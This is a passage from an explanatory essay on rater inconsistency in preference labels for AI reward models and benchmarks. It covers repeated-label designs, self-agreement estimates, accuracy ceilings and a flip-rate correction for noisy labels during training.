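The simulations treat every label as independent, as if each came from a new person. In practice, one rater labels many items with the same habits. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item on one measure rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

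All of this applies to benchmarks, which compare finished models. For training data, labelling many pairs once each seems a sensible default. Repeated labels cost less from an AI judge than from a person, so it may be worth paying for repeats to get soft labels where close pairs matter. The judge's probabilities may provide soft labels at no extra cost.

Even then, a small set of planned repeats from human raters is worth its cost, because adding new raters can't show how often one person changes their mind. A developer with 10,000 pairs could choose 400 at random, spread across many raters, and ask the same people to label them again several days later. If the raters repeated 68% of their verdicts, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

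Anyone using the dataset could then estimate how much the raters' inconsistency weakens it. If the changes were random slips, self-agreement of 63% to 73% would mean close pairs need about 2.2 to 3.8 times as many labels as they would from perfectly consistent raters. If a second rater labelled the same 400 pairs, users could work out how much of the disagreement between people comes from individuals changing their minds.

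Repeated labels also help show the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. If a single rater supplied all the labels and gave the same verdict on 75% of pairs when shown them again, even a perfect model of that rater's usual verdicts would match only 75% to 85% of the rater's new labels. A reward model with 74% accuracy on held-out labels might have little left to learn from them.

Finally, a developer who has estimated the flip rate, e, can account for flips in training. The penalty uses e + (1 − 2e)P instead of P, where P is the probability that the scores give to a label. This undoes the compression of the scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested a general version of this correction on three datasets with deliberately flipped labels. On safety data, the reward model went from explaining 64.2% of the variance in the reference scores to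 explaining 66.8%, and the gains on the other two datasets were similarly modest. The estimate of e should come from repeated labels on clear pairs, because a correction that treats real indecision as error would turn weak preferences into strong ones.
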